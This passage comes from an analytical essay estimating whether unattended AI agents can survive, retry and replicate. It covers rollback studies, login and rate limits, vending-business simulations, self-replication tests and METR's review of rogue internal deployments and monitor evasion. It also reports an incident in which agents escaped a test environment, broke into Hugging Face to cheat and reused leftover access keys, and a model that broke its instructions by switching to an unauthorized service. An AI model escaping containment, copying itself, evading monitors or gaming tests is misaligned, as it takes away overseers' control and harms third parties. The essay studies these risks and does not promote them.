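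In one task, rolling back to just before an error worked better than carrying on or starting over. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalog a set of files, including six deliberately malformed ones that it had to leave unchanged. It ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. When it carried on, it could make new malformed files but couldn't reproduce the originals. Starting over restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs, and none of 26 restarts met every requirement. With rollback, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept its repairs, and finished the task.

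MettleBench probably favors rollback, since many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, rollback raised GPT-5.4's success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. Most runs that were already stuck still failed with rollback. Starting from 50 failed endpoints, agents completed the task 30% of the time with rollback and 8% without it.

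### Restoring the files and keeping the lesson

When Zhuang and colleagues removed parts of their system, GPT-5.4 did worse than with no rollback. Its success rate on MettleBench fell from 87.8% to 51.2% without the notes, and to 43.9% when the system restored the prompt but not the files.

Both results make sense. If only the prompt is rolled back, the agent's record describes files that have since changed. If the files and prompt are both rolled back without a note, the agent faces the same situation with no record of its mistake and may well repeat it.

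In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9% of the time with neither rollback nor notes, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with notes alone, and 76.8% with both.

Their notes keep general facts and leave out claims about the current situation. Suppose an agent finds a key in a drawer, takes it, and later rolls back to before it opened the drawer. "The key is in the drawer" is still useful, but "I have the key" is now false.

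Across ScienceWorld, simulated household chores and a set of general-assistant questions, the method raised average success from 39.2% to 47.0% for Qwen3-14B, from 62.9% to 69.4% for DeepSeek-V3, and from 71.9% to 76.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. Rollback doesn't always help, though. With an earlier method that rolled back about three times as often on ScienceWorld, DeepSeek-V3 averaged only 47.7%, far below its score without rollback.

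Agents may also need training to use rollback well. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Travel Back to Move Forward* that simply giving an agent a rewind tool often lowered its success slightly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model, both to rewind and to write useful notes. In Minesweeper, it won 58.8% of games without rewinding, 63.5% when it could rewind only until it made a fatal move, and 95.3% when it could also return from fatal moves, with up to three attempts in all.

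The last figure bears on the ruin argument because an agent normally can't learn from a ruinous error by making it, but here it could hit a mine, go back, and remember where the mine was. Three independent attempts, each with a 63.5% chance of winning, would win 95.1% of games, so the retries did as well as independent attempts, which is rare for retries. When the agent kept the raw record of the failed branch instead of a short note, it won only 69.7% of games.

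Minesweeper is unusually well suited to retries because a fatal move shows exactly what to avoid. On ScienceWorld, allowing up to three attempts raised the same method's success rate from 62.0% to 71.2%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to 94.5%.

These experiments measured success at tasks, which is closer to p than to c. The agents had no money, logins or hosting of their own to lose. If rollback raised the household agent's success rate by half, roughly as it did for GPT-5.4 mini, p would rise from 5% to 7.5%. With r still at 0.5%, the agent's chance of meeting fifty needs would rise only to 4%. To get near 61%, rollback would have to save the agent from errors that none of these tests included.

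### What rollback leaves unchanged

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state exists, the agent already has permission to write it back, and no outside party has seen the change or acted on it.

Many of the errors that would end an agent's run fail the second or third condition. A backup may still contain a login key, but the key is useless if the provider has revoked it, and getting a new one usually depends on the provider. Restoring the agent's files doesn't return money that has reached someone else's account or make a client forget a message they have read. It also won't reverse a hosting company's decision to close the account.

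Nobody has measured what share of the errors that would be fatal to the household agent involve files. If half do, and the rest involve money, credentials and shutdowns, even perfect backups would bring c only to 50%, which leaves the agent with a 9% chance of meeting fifty needs.

Rollback can also cause errors. An agent restored to a point before it paid a bill has no record of the payment and may pay again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with simulated outside services. The agent repeated an action that had already taken effect in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The usual protection against duplicates often fails after a restore because the agent writes a slightly different request, which the service treats as new.

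Restoring an old version also discards any changes made since. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a whole saved file erased a colleague's later edits every time. Merging the two versions preserved the later edits when they were in different paragraphs, but when both versions had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged. An unattended agent that changes a password on Tuesday and then restores Monday's files could lose the new password and be unable to log in.

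#### Gaps in the backup

A rollback feature may not cover the files an agent is most likely to destroy. Claude Code's rewind feature doesn't track changes made by shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation. The command that reportedly deleted a user's home directory was a shell command, so rewinding would not have restored the files.

Zhuang and colleagues' system covers files changed by commands, but only inside the working folder. Its snapshots also leave out files that contain secrets. That is sensible for an assistant because it avoids making extra copies of passwords, but it means rollback can't restore such a file if the agent deletes it.

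An error can also destroy the backup along with the original. PocketOS had backups, but the request that deleted its database deleted them too. Suppose a backup works 90% of the time when it survives, but a third of the errors that destroy the original also destroy the backup. Then c is at most 60%, and the household agent's chance of meeting fifty needs is 14%. A company can avoid this by having someone else hold a copy that the agent has no permission to delete, but an unattended agent has no such person by default. Other running copies of the agent also offer some protection, though they often share the same accounts.

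### Who starts the recovery

A backup helps only if someone or something uses it. On MettleBench, a program checked every submission and told the agent when it had failed. Zhuang and colleagues list this reliance on outside checks as a limitation. An agent working alone often believes that failed work has succeeded, and then it has no reason to roll back.

Scheduled reviews help somewhat. In the ScienceWorld tests by Yu and colleagues, the success rate was 73.4% when only the agent could ask for a review and 76.8% when the system also scheduled reviews, more often when a run seemed to be going badly. The reviewer was the same model as the agent, so it probably missed some of the same errors.

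Recovery gets harder the longer an error goes unnoticed. A 48-hour grace period for undoing a deletion doesn't help an agent that discovers the deletion on the third day. If a file was damaged a month ago and the agent keeps only a week of backups, every backup contains the damaged file.

The worst case is an agent that has stopped running, because it can't notice anything or ask for a checkpoint. A separate program or a person has to restart it. The owner usually does this for an ordinary assistant, but can also decide to leave it off. Current agents would surely be better than 2023 agents at arranging their own restarts, but a restart program on the same machine still fails if the machine is gone.

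An agent therefore recovers from a fatal error only if the loss is of a kind that a backup can restore, the backup survives, the error is noticed in time, and the restored agent works. If each condition holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, c is 66%, and the household agent has an 18% chance of meeting fifty needs. To raise c to 90%, each condition would have to hold more than 97% of the time.

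## How outside systems respond to repeated attempts

When an agent fails a benchmark task, the benchmark resets before the next attempt. A bank, a hosting company or a customer may remember the failure, and the agent can't change that by restoring its own files. Its tenth attempt may then be less likely to succeed than its first, or more likely to end the run.

### Limits on failed logins

Many services count failed logins. In its digital identity guidelines, NIST, the US standards agency, allows at most 100 failures in a row for most login methods on an account. After that, the service must disable the method until the user registers it with the account again. Someone guessing a random six-digit code 100 times has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in. NIST weighed that risk against the trouble of restoring access for legitimate users. Agencies can set lower limits. For a PIN that unlocks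 a security device, the maximum is ten.

By the retry formula, a limit on attempts caps the chance of success, however cheap the attempts are.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of success if p = 5% | Chance of success if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% |

Login failures usually share a cause. If the household agent has saved the wrong password, it will fail all 100 times the limit allows and lose the account. It could instead stop after three failures and search its notes for the right password before that happens. A limit of 100 would hardly affect the agent if each login had an independent 5% chance of working.

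NIST recommends resetting the count after a successful login, which greatly helps an agent that has to log in regularly. With 100 attempts allowed per login and p at 5%, the agent has a 74% chance of logging in 50 times without a lockout. With 10 attempts allowed per login, it has about a 1% chance of logging in 5 times without one.

### Rate limits and bans

Other limits count requests over time. The code-hosting company GitHub allows most logged-in users 5,000 requests an hour through its programming interface, according to its *Rate limits for the REST API*. It generally allows no more than 500 requests an hour that create content. A program that exceeds a limit gets an error and has to wait. If it keeps sending requests during the wait, GitHub may ban it, so an agent that keeps retrying could lose its access even when its original mistake was harmless.

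GitHub doesn't disclose all its rate limits, and a program can't check how close it is to some of them. If a program keeps hitting one of these, GitHub advises waiting exponentially longer before each retry and giving up after a set number. If the first wait is a minute and each wait is twice as long as the last, ten retries take 17 hours and twenty take two years. Most rate limits clear long before that. But if waiting can't fix the problem, the delays soon make further retries pointless.

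The chat service Discord temporarily blocks any internet address that sends 10,000 invalid requests within ten minutes, according to Discord's *Rate Limits*. Invalid requests include those with an expired login key and those the program has no permission to make. An agent that acts every five seconds would send only 120 requests in ten minutes. But a script with no stopping condition, like the ones Ash left running, could reach the limit in under nine minutes at 20 requests a second. On a home connection, the block might also stop the family's own Discord from working, and someone would probably investigate.

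Copies of an agent can use up each other's attempts. GitHub allows each internet address 60 requests an hour without a login, so ten copies sharing an address would have six each. GitHub also counts all of a user's requests together, so copies logged in to the same account would still share a limit.

### Fees for trying again

Card networks charge sellers for retrying a declined payment too often. Visa allows 20 retries in 30 days if the customer's bank might approve the payment later, according to *Changes to Visa system integrity fees* (2026), a notice from the payment company Checkout.com. An earlier bulletin from Visa set the limit at 15. Sellers pay a fee for every retry beyond the limit, and for any retry if the bank has indicated it will never approve the payment.

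PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties* lists Visa's US fee as 10 cents for a domestic retry and 25 cents for a cross-border one. Mastercard allows 10 retries in 24 hours and 35 in 30 days, then charges 50 cents for each further retry in the US.

These fees are low compared with a $20 job. If each retry had a 5% chance of collecting the money, the seller would have a 64% chance of collecting it within the 20 free retries on a Visa card. Further retries would cost an average of $2 in domestic fees per success with Visa, or $10 with Mastercard. But if the client has closed the account, the chance is zero and each retry only loses money. The seller can use Mastercard's response codes to distinguish these cases. Some codes mean the seller should try again after a certain time, from an hour to ten days, and others mean the seller should never try again.

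For an agent with only one way to receive payments, breaking a card network's retry rules may matter more than paying its retry fees. Mastercard charges no fee for retrying a card that its owner has reported stolen, but according to PayPal, a seller that does this too often can face an investigation.

Cryptocurrency networks charge for failures from the first attempt. On Ethereum, the sender pays the network fee whether or not the transaction succeeds, according to *Gas and fees*. Phantom, which makes a digital wallet, also tells users in *Why was I charged a network fee for a failed transaction?* that the fee is non-refundable. The household agent paid only for electricity, so its $5 covered 50 attempts, with an 8% risk that all would fail. If each attempt also incurred a 50-cent network fee, $5 would cover only eight attempts, with a 66% risk that all would fail. The agent would still make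 a profit on average, since each success would cost $12 and earn $20, but it would probably run out of money before its first success.

### Identity checks and suspension

Payment companies and some hosting companies ask new customers to prove who they are. An agent with no identity of its own cannot legitimately pass such a check, so its chance of success on each attempt is zero and retries don't help. An agent that works through its owner's existing accounts may never face the check, but then it depends on the owner keeping those accounts open.

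A cloud company that suspends an account can cut off the agent's server and backups at the same time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of making the company notice and suspend the account, the chance of suspension is 18% within 20 attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt also has a 5% chance of succeeding, the agent has an 83% chance of succeeding once before the suspension, but only a 16% chance of succeeding ten times.

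That calculation assumes the company responds to every failure the same way. Suppose instead that the risk of suspension is 1% on the first attempt, 2% on the second, and so on, as errors or complaints accumulate. The agent's chance of ever succeeding then falls from 83% to 43%, even with no formal limit on attempts.

A service that remembers failures can also lower p, the agent's chance of success on each attempt, without ending the run. Suppose each failure makes the service trust the agent a little less and cuts p by a tenth. If p starts at 5%, it then falls to 4.5%, 4.05% and so on. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, where pₙ is the chance on attempt n. This is about 40%, even if the agent tries forever. If each failure halves p instead, the total is just under 10%.

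With no risk of ruin, the agent is certain to succeed eventually only if the sum of its chances of success on each attempt, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, grows without limit. Even then, success can take too long to be useful. If the chance is 5% on the first attempt, half of 5% on the second, a third of 5% on the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, but after a million attempts the agent has only a 51% chance of having succeeded.

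### How often websites block automated visitors

Most popular websites have some defense against automated visitors. A 2026 study by Zyte, a web data extraction company, covered nearly 25,000 sites and found at least one technical barrier, such as a limit on request rates, on 81.5% of them, according to IT-Online.

Many popular sites can apparently recognize an automated browser but still let it in. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) reports on visits to the home pages of 10,000 popular sites, using automated browsers that made no attempt to hide what they were. Between 6.8% and 15.2% of the sites blocked them, depending on the browser setup, while 46% of the sites that the researchers could scan checked for at least one clear sign of automation. The study covered only home pages, and sign-up and payment pages may well be stricter.

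The security company HUMAN found that sites blocked 8.2% of AI agent traffic in April 2026 and nearly 9% in May, according to PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing*. These figures cover only traffic that HUMAN could see and recognize as coming from agents.

Blocks aren't independent events with a 9% chance on each attempt, so an agent may not get past one by trying again. Gundelach and colleagues found that blocks depended heavily on which company delivered the site. Of the sites that used Cloudflare, 37.0% blocked at least one of the four browser setups, compared with 5.1% of those that used Google. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.7% of all websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. An agent that fails Cloudflare's checks on one site may therefore fail them on many others, and so may its copies.

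### What agents do when a retry is the wrong response

Many of these systems warn a program before they penalize it. An agent that followed every warning would avoid most bans and retry fees, but current models often respond badly to errors.

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang et al., 2026) built tests from real sessions with Claude Code and OpenClaw. It cut each session just before the agent did something undesirable, then had nine mid-2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, write the next turn. Three models scored each response from 0 to 5, and those averaging at least 4 passed.

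| What the model should have done | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Follow the correction in an error message, or its instruction not to retry | 40.9% |
| Respect a user's rejection instead of repeating an equivalent action | 36.5% |
| Change approach after repeated failures | 25.0% |
| Take account of an identical request still in progress | 13.3% |
| Retry or find another route after a message failed to send | 2.4% |
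| Get a failed job's log before retrying or changing anything | 0.6% |

The 2.4% comes from situations where the models should have persisted but mostly didn't. Making agents retry less would therefore fix some of these problems and worsen others.

In one session, a scheduled job to check share prices needed a software library that wasn't installed. The installer returned an error that listed several workarounds. The original agent instead added an option that wasn't listed and got the same error. When the nine models faced the same choice, four applied one of the listed fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 failed because it instead checked which libraries were already available.

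The pass rates don't show how often agents make these mistakes in normal use, because every test starts after an agent has made one. Across all the tests, 38.1% of failing responses repeated the original mistake, while 57.0% avoided it but still fell short of what the judges wanted. Min and colleagues also didn't score errors that forbid a retry separately from errors that call for a correction, so the 40.9% is only a rough guide to whether agents stop when told to.

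Experiments by Woo and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Llama models had severe trouble stopping when the failed call had been removed from the conversation. The software used in the experiments treats a rate limit as a temporary error and tells the model that retrying the same call should work, without mentioning waiting. An agent that retried immediately on GitHub could risk a ban. Woo and colleagues do caution that repeating a call is appropriate only when it is safe.

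The scaffolding could handle rate limits better than the model. Discord's error responses include the number of seconds to wait, so an ordinary program could hold back further requests until that time had passed, even if the model tried to send them sooner.

### Customers who don't come back

Customers also remember failures. Suppose a client who receives bad work doesn't pay and never returns, while a satisfied client always has another job to offer. If a share g of the agent's deliveries is good, the average client pays for g/(1 − g) jobs before leaving.

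In the earlier example, where a second model checks an agent's work before delivery, an agent that succeeded half the time had a g of 90.9% if the two models' errors were independent, so its average client would pay for ten jobs. The household agent's g was 34.5%, or about one paid job for every two clients. If it shared half of its failures with the verifier, g was 8.7%, or one paid job for every ten or eleven clients. The household agent would therefore have to find new clients constantly, and that is probably the part of the business it does worst.

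A large market can hide this for a long time. With 1,000 potential clients and a g of 34.5%, the household agent would complete about 530 paid jobs before it ran out of clients. At one new client a day, that would take almost three years. Some buyers might also accept unreliable work at a low enough price, particularly if they could check it easily.

Public ratings shorten that time because all the other clients can see one client's complaint. Suppose every bad delivery leads to a bad review, and each bad review cuts the rate of new clients by a tenth. After 30 jobs, the household agent would have about 20 bad reviews and would get new clients at about an eighth of the original rate.

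### Where the limits are weak

Penalties for repeated attempts vary widely by service. GitHub's rate limits are off by default in the version that organizations run on their own servers. In Zyte's study, 18.5% of sites had no detectable barrier to automated visitors. An agent that needs only one of several interchangeable services can try another when one rejects it, unless they all rely on the same company's checks.

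Companies are also starting to give agents access deliberately. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa, Stripe, Coinbase, DoorDash and others have launched command-line tools designed for agents. An agent with its owner's permission can use these openly, which should raise p for tasks such as making a payment. But the tools probably also make it easier for a company to count agents' failures.

Slower attempts may attract less attention, but the agent has to run longer to make them. Suppose a service has a 1% chance of suspending the agent on each attempt if it makes ten a day, and a 0.1% chance if it makes one a day. The owner also has a 1% chance each day of noticing the agent and switching it off, which adds about 0.1% to the risk of each attempt at ten a day and 1% at one a day. The total risk per attempt is about 1.1% either way, so the household agent has the same 82% chance of succeeding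 before the run ends. The slower agent also pays ten times as much server rent per attempt. Slowing down doesn't help with a limit like NIST's either, because it applies to consecutive failures however far apart they are.

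## What happened when agents were left running or tested on copying themselves

Most estimates of how long an agent lasts rest on assumed values of p and r. Several groups have tested agents more directly by letting them run businesses for months, giving them money to keep running, or checking whether they could set up working copies of themselves. These experiments mostly measure p. They provide much less evidence about r or m, because the experimenters usually supplied the machine, the logins and the electricity.

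### Simulated businesses

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine to test whether they could stay coherent over a long run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run, but its shortest run broke down after about 18 simulated days. The model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to restock failed. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business was closing because of "complete system failure", and later sent an emergency email protesting about the fees it still had to pay.

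Nothing irreversible had happened, and the model only had to wait for the delivery. An agent can therefore end a business over a harmless failure if it wrongly decides that the business cannot recover.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has since made the simulation harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each run now lasts a simulated year, some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and a model's score is its average over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unsigned summary, says the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and goes bankrupt after missing ten days. An agent that did nothing could pay for 250 days and so survive about 70% of the year. The final balance is therefore more informative than how long the agent stayed in business.

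Recent models do much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. The models could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then soon sold below it.

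That balance is good evidence that p has risen for this kind of work, but it is an average, so one of the runs could have gone bankrupt. If four runs ended with about $14,000 each and a fifth ended with nothing, the average would be almost the same. Even if none of a model's five runs went bankrupt, its true chance of bankruptcy could be as high as 45% a year, at 95% confidence. Bankruptcy is also the only kind of ruin in the summary's list of rules, which doesn't include the agent deleting its own files or a hosting company closing its account.

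*AutoVend* (2026) describes newer simulations of online stores and a supermarket, and adds one in which an agent runs vending machines at several sites. It argues that final results alone show little about why agents succeed or fail. This also makes survival harder to estimate, because an agent that loses money slowly and one that loses everything through a single bad order can end the year with the same balance.

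### Real shops and real money

Anthropic and Andon Labs also let a model run a real shop in an experiment called Project Vend. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that in the first phase, the model could find suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock, but failed to make a profit because its mistakes added up and customers could exploit its discounts.

The second phase went better, after the shop got a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles. These changes came together, so nobody can tell which helped most. An unattended agent might benefit from a newer model, but nobody would redesign its job after a bad few months. The second phase tested an agent supported by a management team, so it probably overstates how well the same model would do alone.

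Andon Labs later put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript, describes some of the AI's mistakes. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling errors also closed the shop for three days. A business can recover from mistakes like these if it has enough money, but a few days' rent in the bank might not be enough.

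The same transcript describes a test with less help. Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs.

Four failures don't prove that p is close to zero. An agent with the household agent's 5% success rate would fail four times in a row 81% of the time, and the 95% upper confidence limit on p is 53%. Four days is also a short time to find a client, do the work and collect payment. But if each attempt takes four days and p is 5%, the first success takes 80 days on average, and the agent needs some way to pay its bills until then.

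### Agents that pay for themselves

In these business experiments, the agents mostly worked on computers that somebody else kept running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets out what an agent would have to earn to pay its own way. Its expected revenue over some period, E[R], must satisfy

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs on the right are for running the model, outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries.

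For an unreliable agent, the last term can exceed all the others. Each success costs the household agent $32 on a hosted model, and $30.40 of that pays for failed attempts.

But breaking even isn't enough for an agent to survive. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that even an agent with plenty of money depends on a particular machine or account, and shutting that down can disable the agent.

Running out of money doesn't always stop an agent either. 80,000 Hours recounts a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. Claude searched online, found someone offering a free AI model, and used that instead. This broke its instructions, but an agent trying to keep itself running could do the same.

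Conway Research's Automaton project, which began in 2026, was an attempt to create large numbers of self-funding agents. The software is meant to let an agent earn money, improve itself and make copies. Sigil, the project's creator, wrote in *automaton* of having bought more physical servers to provide "more homes for automatons", so a person was still buying the machines, at least at that stage. This growth shows that people wanted to launch agents, but not that the agents could pay for themselves.

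According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and no further instructions. Five stopped running, but the sixth, called Sami, was still running five months later.

If all six faced the same constant risk, one survivor after five months implies that about 30% of the remaining agents failed each month. With six agents, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 67%. An agent that spent under $4 a day could have lasted five months on $600 without earning anything. Sami presumably had some income, since the headline calls it "self-employed".

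The experiment comes closer than the others to measuring survival, but it can't separate p from r, because an agent can die out either by never earning enough or by making one irreversible error. Enterprise DNA is a secondary source, and the story probably spread because one agent survived.

### Tests of separate copying skills

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new machines, and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, in 15 of RepliBench's 20 task groups.

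That result is compatible with a low success rate per attempt. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on only 6.7% of them, about 1 in 15, will have a pass@10 of 50%. This gives some support to the view that retries are enough, provided that a real agent could also make ten attempts at each task.

Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the tasks as "simplified self-replication".

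RepliBench scores tasks separately, but a real agent would have to complete every part of the job in order. If it succeeded 60% of the time at each of four parts, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. With three attempts at each part, that would rise to 77%. The higher figure assumes that the agent can still try again after a failed attempt, which separate task scores can't measure. RepliBench therefore provides evidence about p for parts of the job, but not about r or m.

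*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could write a program that copied itself. A model passed only if the program's copies also made working copies. Five of nine flagship models passed, as did two of seven downloadable models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the eighteen models that the researchers ran on their own hardware passed.

The paper suggests that models small enough to run locally can't yet write what they would need to copy themselves. That may be too strong, because the smallest models had only ten conversations each, and a model with a 5% success rate would fail all ten about 60% of the time. The small models probably didn't all have a 5% rate, but one of them might have.

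One of the two downloadable models that succeeded was Qwen3.6-27B, which NVIDIA suggests for home graphics cards. The researchers used it through an online service, and the compressed version that fits on a home computer may be less capable. Still, a household with a good graphics card might already have a model that can do this.

### Copying inside a supplied cluster

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that managed a service on a cluster, a group of computers on which one command can start more copies of a program. The agents didn't have to find or pay for a machine. When too many users arrived, the service slowed down, and the agent had to get the response time back below 50 milliseconds. The instructions didn't mention replication, but the obvious solution was for the agent to start more copies of itself.

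Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models, with ten trials for each. In the published results for this task, models made at least one copy in 70% to 100% of trials. The number of copies varied much more. Over ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies and never exceeded the number it needed, while Qwen2.5-72B made 66 and exceeded the number it needed in every trial.

m also depends on how long an agent lasts, and the test did not include losing agents, so these figures do not establish an m of 2 for Claude or 6.6 for Qwen. The copies also shared one cluster, whose managers could shut them all down at once. The high success rate mainly shows that agents can easily copy themselves when somebody else provides the machines and permissions.

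The test provides better evidence on whether an agent will try to copy itself at all. The formula m = p/r assumes that it will, but an agent that never tries has an m of zero, however capable it is. When Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini made them in 20% of trials instead of 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial. Copying seems to be rare outside tests that provoke it. Air and colleagues note that the UK institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

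### Copying onto another machine

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole process in one run. An agent had to break into another computer, copy a model's weights and the agent software onto it, and start a working copy there. The table shows how far the models got, excluding runs in which they refused the task.

| Model | Gained control of the target | Copied the weights | Set up a working copy |
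|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

The Claude models almost always broke in, and the improvement came in what they did afterwards. Qwen3.5-122B was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying after it broke in, but did so in only half of the runs where it gained control. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after a second agent had started to a full prompt or a transfer that took too long, which another attempt might fix. Counting refusals as failures lowers Claude Opus 4.6's success rate to 72% and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%.

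In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four machines on three continents. The researchers gave one prompt to the agent on the first machine, and each new copy launched the next attempt without help. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. Such a chain is possible but unusual, since at a 33% success rate per step, three successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time.

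#### What the researchers supplied

The agents had a lot of help. Air and colleagues gave them the address of a computer with a deliberate weakness, no defenses, and a login they could use. In most cases it also had the expensive hardware needed to run the model. In the real world, an agent would have to find such a machine itself, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck. They did not need to test whether the agents could pay for anything or whether anyone would notice them.

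The Claude and GPT results are also limited because those models can't copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' computers. They installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, but each model it installs is a Qwen model with a 19% success rate on the same task, so growth over many generations would depend on Qwen's rate.

The experiment therefore measures p under favorable conditions, and m remains unknown. If each copy of Qwen3.6-27B got one attempt, m would be 0.33 and the population would die out, but with ten attempts m would be 3.3. Even Qwen3.5-122B, whose success rate fell to 6% on the third machine in a chain, would reach an m of 1 with about 16 attempts per copy.

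Air and colleagues say a successful replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour for 10 days would make 240 attempts. With a 33% success rate, it would set up about 80 new copies if every target were as easy as those in the experiment. If only one target in 80 were that easy and the rest were impossible, each copy would set up one new copy on average (m = 1). Nobody has measured the true proportion of easy targets, and it could be far lower.

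The measured success rates are likely to be outdated soon. The AI Security Institute says the length of tasks frontier models can complete in its narrow set of cybersecurity tests has been doubling every few months, and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An agent working inside an AI company already has access to powerful computers, so it can skip many of these steps. METR examined this situation in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged small rogue deployments plausible but not robust against a serious attempt to shut them down.

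At Anthropic, "small" means an agent might be able to set up enough unmonitored computing to run about one copy of a frontier model, according to 80,000 Hours. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks at the company playing a rogue model, expected monitoring to catch such a model within days, or at most weeks.

METR adds that Rein could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also seen Rein's notes and brainstorming. A model doing the same would probably have to write out its plans where monitors could read them, because the models METR studied relied on written reasoning for hard tasks.

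The models were also poor at judging how to avoid attention. Rein wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for evading Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models could barely tell which were effective. Agents made obvious mistakes, such as disguising commands in ways that made them stand out more. To last for weeks, an agent would have to keep its logins working, create backups and communicate with them without leaving traces that exposed it.

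METR found that agents did much worse on tasks where they couldn't improve through small attempts and quick feedback. This is a serious problem for the view that retries are enough. An agent can test its code hundreds of times, but it can't test a plan for avoiding detection that way if being detected once ends the run.

The report combines tests, company information and expert judgment, so it doesn't measure r. As a rough illustration, a deployment with a 10% daily chance of being detected would last ten days on average and have about a 5% chance of lasting four weeks. Setting up copies might not help much, because investigators who found one would look for the others.

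### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment. They broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test. The incident provides unusually detailed evidence of how agents persist when people interrupt them.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been using a shared software service as an improvised message board since May. On July 4 their activity overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. The company revoked the agents' logins and brought a rebuilt version online early on July 6. Tests resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet about 47 hours after the rebuild and started a new message board 16 hours later.

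METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6% of them used the board.

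#### What lasted after the interruption

The agents that restarted the coordination were new ones OpenAI had launched for its tests, not copies that earlier agents had made of themselves to survive the interruption. Activity on the board fell after many runs ended on July 12. Because people supplied the new agents, we can't infer from the incident whether the branching process's m was above or below 1.

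A shared habit did last, as did the information that agents left behind. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some improvised communication between agents, so new runs started with a habit of looking for it. METR reports that the agent that started the main board passed its research to a new agent with the same task about ten hours later, and the new agent then organized hundreds of others. On July 19, agents built on a different OpenAI model found access keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. Because information can outlast the agent that collected it, shutting down individual agents is less effective.

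Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to learn something for the group. A group has an advantage over a single agent here, because if one member ruins its chances but records the result, the others can avoid the same mistake.

#### Persistence on impossible tasks

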